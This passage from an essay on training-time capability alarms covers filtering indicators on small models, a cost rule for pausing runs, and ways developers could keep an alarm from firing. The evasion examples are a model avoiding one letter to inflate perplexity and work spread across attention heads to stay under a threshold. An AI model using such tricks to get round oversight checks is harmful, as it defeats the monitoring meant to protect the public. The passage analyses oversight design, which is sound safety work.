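Small models are useful because they can eliminate bad indicators cheaply. If a measurement rises whether or not a network can learn the task, as one did in Mehendale and Chopra's random-label networks, it makes little sense to spend millions of dollars testing it on a large model. Small runs were also enough to show that Howe's spectral probe was a bad indicator.

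The value of a small-model trial depends on whether indicators that pass it are more likely to work on frontier models. Suppose researchers have 20 candidate indicators, two of which would work on a frontier model. If good indicators pass the trial 80 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, about five will pass on average, of which 1.6 will be good. The share of good indicators rises from 10 percent of the candidates to 31 percent of those that pass. If both kinds pass 20 percent of the time, the share stays at 10 percent, and the trial rejects most of the good indicators as well as the bad ones.

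So even rejecting an indicator because it failed in small models requires some connection between small and large models. That connection is strongest when the cause of the failure doesn't depend on size, such as when the indicator responds to the experimenter's intervention or just to the passing of time. It is weaker when the indicator needs many different examples or a large network to average out noise, because such an indicator might fail on a toy task but work at larger scale.

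Researchers could test whether results on toy tasks carry over to language models by ranking the same indicators on both, using language models of increasing size. Toy trials would be a useful filter if the rankings stayed similar, but if they changed at each size, skeptics who doubt this would be right. Either way, passing on toy tasks would justify only a larger trial of the indicator.

### What should an alarm trigger?

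Howe's alarm typically goes off when 16 percent of the time before the event remains. If an ability were due to appear on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would go off around day 51, leaving nine days. A developer whose full set of tests takes two weeks would have to pause training to finish them before the ability appeared. It would need to decide beforehand who can stop the run, which tests to do and what result would allow training to resume.

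The decision depends on costs. Let $C$ be the cost of pausing for a full test and $M$ the cost of a miss, in which staff start using the model without knowing that it has the ability. If a pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability $p$ that the model has or is about to gain the ability satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{M}$$

Suppose a pause costs \$10 million in idle computers, staff time and delay, and a miss costs \$500 million. The developer should then pause when $p$ is above 2 percent. Suppose also that 5 percent of runs gain the ability, and that the indicator has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. After an alarm, $p$ is 46 percent, so the developer should pause. Without an alarm, $p$ is 1.1 percent, so the developer can continue.

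If a miss costs \$5 billion instead, the developer should pause whenever $p$ is above 0.2 percent. The 1.1 percent that remains without an alarm is now too high, and the developer should do the full test every time. The average costs per run are:

| Policy | A miss costs \$500 million | A miss costs \$5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | \$25 million | \$250 million |
| Pause every run for a full test | \$10 million | \$10 million |
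| Pause only after an alarm | \$5.9 million | \$50.9 million |

With these figures, relying on the indicator alone is the cheapest policy only if a miss costs less than about \$900 million. Above that, developers could run extra tests in response to an alarm, but they would still need to run the scheduled tests when there is no alarm.

Misses also matter more than false alarms here. Ten control runs without an alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 26 percent. With the \$500 million figure, raising that rate from 5 to 26 percent increases the average cost from \$5.9 million to \$7.9 million. Lowering the hit rate from 80 to 60 percent instead increases it to \$10.8 million, more than the cost of testing every run. Frequent false alarms would do further damage if staff learned to ignore alarms.

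Developers sometimes delay releases for safety reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety measures could keep up. Anthropic has also tied a smaller action to a capability level by promising a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include testing, audits and speed limits on AI development.

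Once an alarm can stop an expensive run, the developer has a reason to keep it from going off. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might not be. Similarly, a developer could keep every attention head just below Howe's threshold by spreading the work over several heads, possibly without meaning to.

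Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit of this kind needs either good faith or competent outside auditors who can read the training code and data. Outside evaluators are starting to get such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. A team with that access could hold the list of blocked runs, check the frozen rule before training begins, and record every alarm, including those the developer ignores.
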